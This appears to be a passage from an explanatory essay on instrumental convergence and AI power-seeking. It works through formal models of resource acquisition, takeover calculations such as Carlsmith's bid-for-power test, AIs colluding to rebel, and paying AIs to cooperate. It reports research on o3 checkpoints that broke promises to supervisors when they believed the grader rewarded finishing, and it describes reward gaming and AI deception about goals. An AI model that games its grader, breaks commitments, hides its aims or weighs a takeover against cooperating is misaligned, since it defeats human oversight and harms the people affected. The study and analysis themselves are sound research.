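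The argument about resources can go wrong in the same way. Seeking extreme resources would serve almost any goal better than seeking none, which gives almost any agent a reason to prefer the first to the second. But an agent with that reason is dangerous only when those are its only two options, and that will rarely be the case. Sharadin suggests that we could make it rarer still by guaranteeing every agent a basic income.

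A reason to seek extreme rather than *moderate* resources would be much more worrying, but many goals don't provide one. If Sharadin wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, a dollar will do as well as a million. Someone who wants to be middle class would be worse off with the million. So the comparison that holds for almost any goal isn't the dangerous one between extreme and moderate resources.

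This objection doesn't depend on Sharadin's account of promotion. On Elson's account, almost any agent has *some* reason to seek extreme resources, but we would still need to know whether seeking moderate resources would be better.

Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal by making the world fit it better. If an agent wants to count the grains of sand on a beach, acquiring a galaxy doesn't add to the count. If Sharadin has a million dollars and gets one more, that doesn't bring the world closer to one in which Sharadin has the gum. On this view, seeking resources promotes a goal only if the goal itself involves having them. But this view excludes most subgoals, such as Julie's drive to the shop. Sharadin acknowledges that if raising a goal's probability also counts as promoting it, the question about alternatives arises again.

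### Having more and trying to get more

Getting gum is an easy goal, whereas computing π is open-ended. Sharadin replies that Bostrom means his conclusion to hold for almost any goal but hasn't shown that most goals are open-ended.

Sharadin also distinguishes *having* extreme resources from *pursuing* them, much as Gallow did when he said he wouldn't try to become a billionaire. Pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones, and failure may be more devastating. So even an agent with an open-ended goal may do better to pursue moderate resources.

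Whether it does depends on how much the agent could gain. Suppose a modest plan is certain to produce a trillion digits of π, while an ambitious plan produces 20 trillion if it works and none if it fails. If the agent values every digit equally, it should choose the ambitious plan only if the chance of success is more than 5%. But if success would produce a billion times as many digits as the modest plan, a chance of just over one in a billion is enough. Bostrom is thinking of gains on that scale, so the difficulty of achieving them may not deter such an agent. It could also start computing with moderate resources while it worked on getting more.

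Sharadin adds in a note that even if agents have these dangerous reasons, the reasons are probably very weak, perhaps as weak as a reason can be. Their weakness would be reassuring if the agent had stronger reasons to do something else, but Bostrom's best reply to the gum example is about an agent that has none.

### Counting the paperclips again

Suppose an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and it has made them. Bostrom points out that it could use extra resources to check that there really are 32 and that they all meet the specifications. It could correct any mistake it found and then check again. Each check would do less good than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no relevant downside and it had no better option.

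In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the general problem *infrastructure profusion*, in which an agent puts most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, at our expense. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of the relevant chapter, gives the example of an agent that wants ten paperclips but never stops, because it always gains more by becoming surer that it has ten.

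The same reasoning applies to gum. The shop might have sold Sharadin a fake, or Sharadin might misremember buying it. So having a million dollars could make success slightly more likely than having one dollar would, even if nobody would normally bother to get that much.

But checking helps only if the agent can still correct a mistake. Sharadin wanted to buy the gum *right now*, and no later check can affect whether that happened. A goal with a deadline therefore gives the agent no reason to keep checking after the deadline. But if you asked for milk "as soon as possible", late milk is better than none, so the agent that fetched it might keep checking that it had arrived.

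### How much is enough?

Suppose success is worth 1 to an agent, and that with r units of resources its chance of success is 1 − e^(−r). Each further unit then removes about 63% of the remaining chance of failure. If each unit costs c, the agent's expected utility is:

1 − e^(−r) − c × r

A little more of the resource is worth getting as long as e^(−r) is greater than c. So the best amount is:

r = ln(1/c)

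If a unit costs 0.01, the agent should get about 4.6 units, which give it a 99% chance of success. If a unit costs a hundredth of that, 0.0001, it should get about 9.2 units, only twice as many.

Other goals may respond differently. Checking might reduce the risk more slowly, so that the chance of success is r/(r + 1). The best amount is then 1/√c − 1. Or value might grow in proportion to resources, as it would if every unit produced the same number of digits of π and the agent valued every digit equally. Here is how many units the agent should get in each case:

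| Cost of a unit | Chance of success is 1 − e^(−r) | Chance of success is r/(r + 1) | Every unit is worth 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.5 | 4.8 | None |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 99 | No limit |
| One trillionth | 27.6 | 999,999 | No limit |

If an agent gives up nothing to acquire resources, there is no limit in any column. Bostrom is therefore right about the case he describes, in which further checks have no relevant downside. When there is a downside, an agent with a modest goal will stop somewhere, but an agent whose gains are proportional to its resources will continue as long as each unit brings it more than it gives up.

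An agent may be dangerous even if it stops acquiring resources at some point. We needn't worry about an agent that wants 4.6 units if a unit is a set of kitchen scales, but we should if a unit is a continent.

An open-ended goal needn't lead to unlimited acquisition either. An agent could always want more digits but care less about each additional one, so that r units' worth of digits had a value of 1 − e^(−r). It would then stop at 4.6 units in the second row, like the agent that wants 32 paperclips. So we need to know how much the agent values the next digit, as well as whether it wants one.

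Impatience doesn't necessarily limit how many resources an agent would try to acquire. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate and could send out another probe in 100 million years. The resources the probe would gather are worth very little to the agent today, but discounting reduces the value of the resources used to send it by the same factor. If the probe would be worth sending without discounting, it is still worth sending with it.

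The probes also change the calculation for modest goals. If acquiring each unit takes 0.01 off the agent's utility, acquiring 4.6 units leaves it with an expected utility of about 0.944. Suppose it could instead launch one self-copying probe, which would make success practically certain. It should launch the probe if doing so takes less than 0.056 off its utility, even though it only wants 32 paperclips. But that reduction has to include everything the agent dislikes about launching the probe, such as the effects on places it cares about.

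### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) examines when an agent would take resources from a place it doesn't care about. In the paper's model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Its actions can change a region, use up resources or produce more. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and chooses the strategy with the highest total value.

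They call a series of actions in a region a *cheap lunch* if it gives back all the resources it uses and produces some more. Building solar panels might be one, since the panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems, each about a cheap lunch that the agent can fit in with its plans for the other regions:

- If the agent is indifferent to the region, at least one of its best strategies takes resources from it.
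- If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, *all* its best strategies take resources from the region.
- The same is true if the agent does care about the region, as long as it would gain more elsewhere than it could possibly lose there.

The proofs are short because taking the free lunch uses nothing the agent needs for its other plans. An agent that is indifferent to the region loses nothing by taking resources from it.

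Their example is a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt out. The agent gets a unit of energy by burning a 0 or a 1, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible but may care more about some regions than others. Suppose there are two regions with four bits each. The agent's favourite region starts as 0000, and each 1 there is worth 1 to it. We live in the other region, which is 1010, and we like it that way. With X for a burnt bit, the agent's best strategy leads to:

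| Value to the agent of each 1 in our region | Our region at the end | The agent's favourite region at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | XXXX | 1111 |
| 0.6 | 1X1X | 111X |
| 3 | 1111 | 1XXX |

If the agent doesn't care about our region, it burns everything we have. If it cares a little, it burns only our 0s. If it cares a lot, it sacrifices most of its favourite region to fill ours with 1s, so we don't keep 1010 in any of these cases.

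Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that anyone who expects a powerful agent to leave us alone has to argue that taking the Earth's resources would use up at least as much as the agent gained. They find this implausible, since every square metre of land receives roughly ten million joules of sunlight a day. They also think it isn't enough to point out that space contains far more energy, because the agent could take that energy and the Earth's too.

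This last point is much stronger for some goals than for others. Suppose the agent that wants 32 paperclips has collected 13.8 units from the asteroids, so that its chance of failure is about one in a million. The Earth's resources can then add no more than a millionth to its expected utility. If ruining the Earth would lower its utility by even a thousandth, it should leave us alone. The agent that values every digit of π equally gains as much from the Earth's energy as it would have without the asteroids, so a slight concern for us may not be enough to stop it.

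### What the model leaves out

Tarsney objects that results based on such specific assumptions about the environment give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real regions don't have sharp boundaries. They also assume that the agent stands outside the world it acts on, and that it always finds the best strategy, which would require it to be more or less omniscient.

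The model also restricts the agent's values. The agent cares only about the final state, not about how long it takes to get there. Gallow classes this as a small-world model, in which the agent can't care about its choices themselves. An agent unwilling to steal, for example, would not fit the model if stealing and buying led to the same final state.

Thorstad finds the theorems about indifference unsurprising, since agents readily use up things whose welfare they care little about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans. The instrumental convergence thesis is supposed to cover agents that do care about us, and for them the third theorem implies only that they will take resources from us if they gain enough elsewhere. Most decision makers sometimes reallocate resources, and often they should. To predict a catastrophe, we would have to show that the agent is likely to find a trade that permanently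 disempowers humanity and to think it worthwhile.

Thorstad also points out that somebody has to choose how much the agent values each region, and designers would naturally give ours a high value. This would help, but it may not be enough. In the last row of the table, the agent cares about our region three times as much as its favourite one, and it still replaces what we like with what it likes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect real agents to do something similar because human preferences are complicated and an agent's goals would be independent of them. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what their theorems establish. That is true, so we can't use the model to estimate how likely designers are to get the agent's values right.

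Thorstad also suggests some simple safeguards. Designers could cap the agent's utilities or make it averse to risk. They could also have it multiply the value of each act by the probability that people would judge the act not to be morally catastrophic. Suppose a harmless plan is worth 2 and has a 99% chance of passing that test, while a ruthless plan is worth 100 and has a 1% chance. The agent would score them at 1.98 and 1 and choose the harmless plan. But if the ruthless plan were worth 1,000, it would score 10, and the agent would choose it instead. An agent with uncapped utilities would therefore need a stricter rule, such as Thorstad's suggestion of ignoring any act whose probability of passing is too low.

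### Do costs fall as ability rises?

Bostrom expects that an agent with advanced technology will have to give up very little to get resources, but as Gallow pointed out, whether giving something up counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants. The number c in our calculation therefore depends on both what the agent gives up to get a unit of resources and how much it minds.

Suppose one agent minds only the time it spends acquiring resources, which lowers its utility by 0.01 per unit. A second agent minds the time equally but also dislikes disturbing wild land, which lowers its utility by another 0.01 per unit. Each has a 1 − e^(−r) chance of success with r units. If both become a hundred times faster, the first agent's loss per unit falls to 0.0001, and its best amount rises from 4.6 units to 9.2. The second agent's loss falls only from 0.02 to 0.0101, and its best amount rises from 3.9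 units to 4.6, because it still minds disturbing the land even though time has become nearly irrelevant. It might also use its greater ability to find a less damaging way to get resources, but we would expect it to look for one only if we knew that it cared about the land.

A more capable agent can also do more with each unit. If it uses resources k times as efficiently, its chance of success is 1 − e^(−k × r), and the best amount becomes:

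r = ln(k/c) / k

If the first agent becomes ten times as efficient as well as a hundred times faster, it should get only about 1.15 units, a quarter of what it wanted before it improved, even though each unit takes a hundredth of the effort to get. Greater efficiency has the opposite effect on an agent whose gains are proportional to its resources. If each unit produces ten times as many digits of π, its value to the agent rises from 0.02 to 0.2, and the agent will accept ten times as much effort to get the next one.

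## Gaining power over others

An agent can do more if it has more energy and raw materials, stays in operation, learns more and keeps its options open. Tarsney suggests treating most of the subgoals on the usual lists as ways of gaining or keeping *power*, the ability to influence what happens. We could then ask whether agents with very different goals would seek power, instead of asking about each subgoal separately. Whether those agents would take power from others is a separate question, because one agent can sometimes gain power without anyone else losing any.

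### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney represents a decision as a tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A *strategy* specifies what the agent will do at each of its choice points, which may include choosing at random. Each strategy gives every outcome a definite probability, and Tarsney calls the resulting set of probabilities a *lottery*. The agent therefore has a set of lotteries to choose from at any position in the tree, and an agent that maximises expected utility will value the position by the best lottery it can reach from there.

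Suppose a council is going to put a park, a library or a car park on an empty site. An agent could be in one of three positions:

- **The onlooker** has no influence, and each plan has a one in three chance.
- **The park campaigner** can leave things as they are or raise the park's chance to 60%, which leaves 20% for each of the other plans.
- **The chair** can raise the chance of any one plan to 60%, which leaves 20% for each of the others.

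We don't know which plan the agent likes, so Tarsney gives it a random utility function. As before, swapping the values of two outcomes must give an equally likely assignment of values. Tarsney also assumes that we can't rule out any range of utility functions in advance, and that there is no chance of the agent valuing all outcomes equally, since it would then have no goal.

Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent has to choose between two positions, one of which has more power by some definition. Power in that sense is:

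- *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other one
- *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to choose the more powerful position
- *absolutely* convergent if it chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

These have to hold for every way of assigning probabilities to utility functions that meets the three conditions.

### Being able to do everything and more

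Under Tarsney's first definition, one position has more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Power in this sense is strictly convergent, and the chair has more of it than the campaigner, who has more than the onlooker.

The proof starts from the fact that extra lotteries can't make a position worse. If the campaigner can reach a lottery that the onlooker can't, then some utility function ranks it above everything the onlooker can reach. Any utility function that is similar enough will do the same, and a random agent has some chance of having one of these. All other agents are indifferent and choose at random.

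Here, the campaigner's position is better for an agent that values the park above the average of the three plans. If the agent's values for the plans are independent draws from the same bell curve, that happens half the time. Otherwise the agent is indifferent between the two positions and can choose at random, so it has a 75% chance overall of choosing to be the campaigner rather than the onlooker.

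The second definition requires the more powerful position to extend the weaker one in every direction. Whatever lottery the onlooker faces, the chair can shift a little probability from any plan to any other. Power in this sense is absolutely convergent. Unless an agent values all outcomes equally, it would improve on the weaker position's best lottery by moving some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the stronger position always lets it do that. An agent that values the three plans at 1, 0.5 and 0 expects a value of 0.5 as the onlooker and 0.7 as the chair.

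Tarsney points out that agents will accept some loss or risk to gain power of this second kind. How much they will accept depends on what they want. An agent that values the plans at 0.52, 0.5 and 0.48 would gain only 0.008 by becoming chair, so a nuisance that lowered its utility by 0.01 would deter it. Even absolute convergence therefore establishes only the usefulness claim, that more power would be better to have. The pursuit claim still depends on what the agent must give up.

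With some idealisation, these results also cover survival and information. An agent that survives could do nothing, and so get the same lottery it would have got if something had destroyed it. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can still act as if it hadn't learned it. But Tarsney accepts that real choices rarely meet these conditions, because nearly every action rules out some option that another would have left open. For example, the agent might have to move to the town to become chair, and so lose options it would have had by staying where it was.

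### Power over different things

Someone who campaigns for the library seems to have exactly as much power as someone who campaigns for the park, but neither can reach all the lotteries available to the other. Tarsney's third definition handles such cases by saying that one position has at least as much power as another if, after some relabelling of the outcomes, it offers all the other's lotteries.

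This kind of power is weakly convergent. Since we have no reason to expect the agent to prefer one plan to another, it is as likely to favour a set of lotteries as a relabelled copy of that set. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive.

Adding them may not make it any more attractive either. In an example of Tarsney's, adapted here to our council, one position offers a single lottery and the other offers two:

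| Lottery | Park | Library | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one in the first position | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| One of two in the second position | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| The other in the second position | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap the labels "park" and "library", the second position offers everything the first does and more. But the agent chooses the first position if it prefers the park and the second if it prefers the library, so it is equally likely to choose either. The extra lottery is valuable only to agents that would have chosen the second position anyway.

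Tarsney's fourth definition avoids this by requiring the stronger position to extend the relabelled copy in every direction, and power in this sense is strictly convergent. Some agents only slightly prefer the weaker position to its copy, and the extension is worth more to them than that difference, so they choose the stronger position. No agent switches the other way, so an agent is more likely than not to prefer the stronger position. This preference still isn't certain, because the weaker position may offer influence over the outcomes that a particular agent cares about most.

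### A veto or the chair?

Now suppose the agent could instead be an inspector, who can veto one plan and leave the other two with equal chances. Does the inspector have more power than the chair? Here is what the two positions are worth to two different agents:

| What the agent wants | Inspector | Chair |
|---|---|---|
| Anything except the car park | 1 | 0.8 |
| Only the park | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please would rather be able to prevent its worst outcome than promote its best one, and the reverse is true of an agent that is hard to please. Suppose an agent values its favourite plan at 1, its least favourite at 0 and the remaining one at m. The inspector's position is then worth (1 + m)/2 to the agent and the chair's is worth 0.6 + 0.2m, so it will prefer the inspector's veto if m is more than a third.

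Tarsney's conditions allow almost all agents to be easy to please, or almost all to be hard to please. He uses a general version of this case to prove that no ranking of *every* pair of positions can be even weakly convergent. If the agent's three values were independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it would prefer the veto two times out of three. But ignorance of the agent's goals doesn't justify that assumption about them.

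The problem largely disappears when an agent could get something close to absolute power. Deciding the whole matter alone would be worth 1 to the agent, whichever plan it liked best, so no other position could be better. If its decision took effect 98% of the time, with a 1% chance of each of the other two plans, it would still prefer this power to the veto unless m was above about 0.98.

So Tarsney thinks we can learn more from convergence about AI agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would tempt most of them unless they already had excellent prospects or would have to give up a great deal. We can learn much less if they live in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't hope for such power, and where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

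Some agents may also dislike power itself. If there were no limit to how strong this dislike could be, no kind of power would be absolutely convergent. Tarsney suspects that weaker forms of convergence would still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's desires should think the agent as likely to enjoy power as to dislike it.

### When others lose

An agent can gain power in all of Tarsney's senses without taking any from us. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that if any of them suggested a topping, the rest would agree. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't give way, because one person can then get what she wants only if the others can't stop her.

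Predictions of catastrophe depend on an agent that would take power from us on an enormous scale. Thorstad examines a well-known argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which has six steps: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build *aligned* agents, whose goals are what we intend, than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all its power; and (6) that loss would be an existential catastrophe.

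Thorstad thinks this argument requires more than the pursuit claim. Many intelligent agents must also be likely to seek power *to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded*. He pursues money, in that he hopes to be paid every month, but as we saw, he wouldn't rob a bank for it. Very few people seek control over the whole world, partly because they would fail, but also because most don't find the prospect appealing. Showing that an agent has a use for power doesn't show how much power it would seek.

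That seems right, but Thorstad's claim about *many* agents may be stronger than the argument requires. In his fourth step, Carlsmith claims only that some misaligned systems will seek power over people. If a hundred agents each had an independent 1% chance of trying to take over, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would try. Tarsney similarly says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Someone who defends the argument this way still has to explain why even a few agents would try to take over, and why people or the other agents couldn't stop them.

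### How misaligned would an agent have to be?

A common explanation is that we will soon deploy misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad finds this explanation in the work of Carlsmith, Leonard Dung, and Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, and calls it the argument from misalignment. He objects that it requires two different kinds of misalignment.

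An AI system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, because it has a goal we would rather it didn't have. It wouldn't be surprising if we deployed many systems with flaws like this, but nobody expects such a system to overthrow humanity for the sake of tea. To do that, it would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or value something else so much that getting more of it could outweigh that loss. For example, an agent that counted the loss of human control as −1,000 and each digit of π as +1 would need only 1,001 extra digits to outweigh the loss. Thorstad accepts that agents like these would be dangerous, but he sees little reason to expect us to build them.

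One reason people give is that we may reward a system for the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours so that it can test more treatments.

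Thorstad replies that a capable system wouldn't need such crude instructions. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best language model available, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and explained why that would be wrong.

Another reason is that training may teach a system the wrong goal, as it did with the agent that collected keys. Researchers trained another agent to harvest trees in places where there were plenty of them. It learned to chop as fast as it could, and destroyed the forest in places where trees were scarcer. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become rarer as systems become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. The known examples mostly involve very simple systems, and none comes close to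 the sort of failure that would lead an agent to disempower humanity.

GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that a language model can understand what we mean by an instruction, which Russell's imaginary system failed to do, but it is weaker evidence about what a system wants. Ngo and Bales point out that an agent with misaligned goals may have a reason to deceive us about them, and Thorstad agrees that a system that wished to disempower us would gain little by saying so. A capable system would therefore give the same answer whether it cared about the patients or only wanted us to think it did. This doesn't show that any system has misaligned goals, but it means that we would need other evidence to find out, so the disagreement about how likely severe misalignment is remains open.

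### A bid for power and its best alternative

Carlsmith now thinks his earlier work was too vague about why an agent with *some* reason to seek power would actually seek it. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), he suggests comparing the agent's best "rogue" option, in which it seeks power in ways its developers didn't intend, with its best non-rogue option.

This is our test for pursuing a subgoal again, with cooperation as the alternative. Let p be the chance that a bid for power succeeds. Set the value of success at 1 and the value of failure at 0, and let b be the value of the best cooperative option on the same scale. The bid is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is just p, so the agent should make it only if:

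p > b

If an agent could get almost nothing by cooperating, b would be close to 0, and even a small chance of success would be worth taking. If cooperating would get the agent 90% of what success would, it should make the bid only if it is more than 90% sure of succeeding.

Carlsmith's own example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but if she did, she would have to live abroad under a false name. Suppose living that way is worth 80 to her, keeping her job is worth 50, and getting caught is worth 0. On our scale, b is 50/80, or about 0.63, which is higher than her chance of success, so she should keep her job. If that chance rose to 70%, she should steal the money.

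But she may also mind lying and stealing. If this took 35 off the value of the theft, a successful theft would be worth only 45 to her. She would then keep her job even if she were certain to get away with stealing, like Thorstad at the bank. Carlsmith calls this aversion *inhibition* and separates it from how much the agent wants what success would bring, how much it dislikes failure, and how satisfied it is with the alternative.

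We could therefore discourage a bid for power by making it less likely to succeed, by improving the alternative, or by giving the agent different desires. Carlsmith notes that societies similarly prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Neither method has to work perfectly if the two together are enough.

### When taking over is easy

According to Carlsmith's earlier post, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the classic argument for expecting AI systems to take over relies heavily on their being able to do so very easily and in many ways. If an agent is almost certain to succeed, it needn't worry about failing. If it has many routes to power, it can probably find one that its inhibitions don't forbid. For example, an agent with a strict rule against lying might find a way to mislead people that it doesn't count as a lie. When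 both conditions hold, even a slight preference for being in control is enough to make taking over worthwhile for the agent.

When an attempt to gain power is less certain to succeed, a slight preference for the result is no longer enough to justify it. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make one paperclip, and it is 99.9% sure that it has. It could take over the world to keep checking, like the agent that wanted 32 paperclips. But if there were a 1% chance that the takeover would fail and people would destroy the paperclip, the agent's chance of having one would fall to 99% at best. Here p (0.99) is less than b (0.999), so the agent should not attempt the takeover.

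An agent that could easily gain power may also not much want what it would get. Carlsmith observes that you might like to be handed a flourishing kingdom, but that this is no reason to seize one if you would have to destroy it with nuclear weapons first. The agent may also have better things to do. Someone who wanted to make a paperclip and spend the week with his family would be unlikely to leave them for a month of hacking and construction work to make the paperclip slightly more certain.

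Greater ability can raise both p, the chance of taking over, and b, the value of cooperating, so it doesn't settle which option is better. A reader of the post argued that as taking over becomes easier, its advantage over compromise may shrink. A capable AI could instead sell its services, buy a vast number of paperclips and avoid a war that other AIs might join on our side. Suppose an agent's chance of taking over rises from 0.3 to 0.8 as it improves. If the value of cooperating also rises, from 0.4 to 0.9, the agent should cooperate throughout. If that value stays at 0.4, the agent should cooperate at first and try to take over later.

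Another reader expected b to stay close to zero because a misaligned AI's values would have almost nothing in common with ours. This reader also thought such an AI would choose plans that looked harmless but gradually improved its position. In our terms, the agent would be waiting until p was higher, so its good behaviour in the meantime wouldn't show that it preferred cooperation in the long run.

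Which reader is right depends both on what an AI system wants and on what we would let it have. An agent that wants paperclips benefits from trade only if people let it own and spend money. If people would modify it or shut it down as soon as they discovered its goal, high ability would not raise b.

Several AIs could also take over together, even if none could do so alone. Carlsmith notes that they would have to be able to coordinate, and that each might get less from success if they wanted different things. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of taking over alone and a 90% chance with nine equal partners. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, and the whole world is worth 1 to it, then acting alone is worth 0.3 and a 90% chance of a tenth of the world is worth 0.09. It would rather act alone than join the others, or cooperate with us if that is worth more than 0.3.

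### Buying an agent's cooperation

The research organisation Forethought proposes raising b directly by paying AI systems to cooperate and letting them spend the money largely as they like. Its *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) shows that the payment needed depends on how an agent values additional resources.

Suppose a misaligned agent has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, we would have to offer it more than half the universe to dissuade it. This would be a terrible deal for us, and the agent might not believe we would keep our word. If it thought there was only a 51% chance that we would, we would have to offer it about 98% of the universe.

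Forethought therefore suggests training agents to care less about each additional dollar. In its main example, w dollars are worth 1 − e^(−0.01w) to the agent. It values $100 at about 0.63 and $500 at about 0.99, and no amount of money is worth more than 1. The whole universe is then hardly better than $500. If s is the agent's chance of successfully rebelling and k is its chance of getting paid for cooperating, the payment has to be more than:

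100 × ln(k / (k − s))

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Chance that we pay | Smallest sufficient offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $82 |
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 95% | 90% | No offer is enough |

These sums are the present value of everything we would pay the agent. If we discount future payments at 10% a year, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. One agent can therefore demand half the universe while another, with the same belief about a rebellion's chances, accepts a few cents a day.

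The proposal works only if the agent thinks we are more likely to give it what we promised than it is to succeed in rebelling. Forethought accepts that this may not be true of extremely powerful systems, but expects weaker ones to come first and hopes that they could help us align their successors. The proposal could also fail if the agent finds partners to rebel with, because making it care less about additional resources removes its reason to avoid sharing them. The agent in this example values a tenth of the universe almost as much as all of it, so it would much prefer a 90% chance of sharing power to a 30% chance of having it all.

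An agent can also care too little about additional money to cooperate. If it valued w dollars at 1 − e^(−w), it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Forethought's main example avoids this problem, since its agent values the theft at about 0.09 and cooperation at about 0.50.

Many agents might never need such an offer. Like the agent that fetched milk, an agent with only ten minutes to finish a piece of code may have no time to gain power and then use it, as Carlsmith points out. Some of the work we want AI systems to do, such as helping a company grow, does require planning for years. But in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith argues that we don't have to build systems that pursue long-term results as hard as they can, and that strange or flawed motives are much less of a problem in systems that don't.

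## Whether language models adopt subgoals for reasons

We could stipulate what Sia and the courier believed and wanted because they are imaginary. With a real AI system we have to find out, and its behaviour can mislead us. Suppose a language model copies itself to another server. It has adopted a subgoal for a reason only if it did this because it expected the copy to help with something it wants. It might instead be imitating the AI systems in stories in its training data, following an instruction it misunderstood, or repeating a habit that earned high scores in training.

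One way to tell these cases apart is to change one belief or goal, keep everything else the same, and see whether the behaviour changes as we would expect if the agent were acting for the proposed reason. For example, if Ines takes her umbrella to stay dry, she should leave it at home once she learns that it is full of holes. But if she takes it because she promised to return it to a friend, learning about the holes should make no difference.

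### Do language models have beliefs to change?

This test assumes that a language model has something like beliefs and desires, which philosophers dispute. According to Daniel Dennett, we take the *intentional stance* towards a system when we predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires that it will act on. On his view, the system is an agent if this works well and we would miss something important by describing only its low-level workings. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies this criterion to AI systems and concludes that the usefulness of treating them as agents is at least good evidence that they are.

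A language model may give different answers to different users, or to the same question in different words. If it tells one person that a bridge is safe and another that it isn't, it is hard to say which it believes. But people are inconsistent too, and a model might have stable beliefs about some subjects and not others. We can investigate how stable its beliefs are.

Other theories of belief place requirements on a system's internal workings. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers theories ranging from those that require only suitable dispositions to those that require internal representations, and finds that almost all of them suggest that language agents can have beliefs and desires. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, one of the less demanding, an agent desires something if it is inclined to act in ways that would probably bring it about if the agent's beliefs were true. An agent believes something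 if it is inclined to act in ways that would probably satisfy its desires if that belief and its others were true.

Stalnaker defines belief and desire in terms of each other, so a single action fits many combinations of the two. A model that writes a program in a certain style might want to please its user and believe that the user likes the style. It could just as well want a high score and believe that the style earns one. We can tell these explanations apart only by seeing what the model does when its beliefs are different.

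### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a grader, usually automatic, scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The developers hope the model will learn to do what they intend, but it may instead learn to work out what will score well and do it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. As long as what the developers want also scores well, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way.

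The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company style guides and meeting transcripts. The documents described what various authorities preferred but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model couldn't just copy the behaviour. It would have been simpler to tell the model in its instructions that the grader wants something else, but the model might not believe this or might suspect a test. When the researchers tried it on GPT-5.5, the model took the conflict between grader and user for a test and sided with the user.

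It was difficult to change one of a model's beliefs without changing others. In an early version of the experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain programming style. It inferred that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style. A model that cares only about its users might similarly infer that they like whatever the grader likes.

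Højmark and colleagues dealt with this by giving two copies of the model opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader preferred single quotation marks in programs while users preferred double ones. The other learned the reverse. If each copy uses the marks it believes the grader prefers, a wish to please users can't explain its choice.

They first tried the method on three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trying to please. It was less reliable on three other sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

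The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, or versions saved during training, of OpenAI's o3 model, all from before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and European law. When the conflict in the documents was between two of those other authorities, the results changed much less between checkpoints.

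A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its promise and finishing a programming task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. Here is how often they broke the promise:

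| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the model's belief multiplied the odds that it would break its promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. A model that wanted to please the leadership would have broken its promise more often in the right-hand column, while one that cared only about finishing would have broken it equally often in both. The late checkpoint also behaved very differently under the two beliefs when the researchers gave it a chance to falsify a regulatory report.

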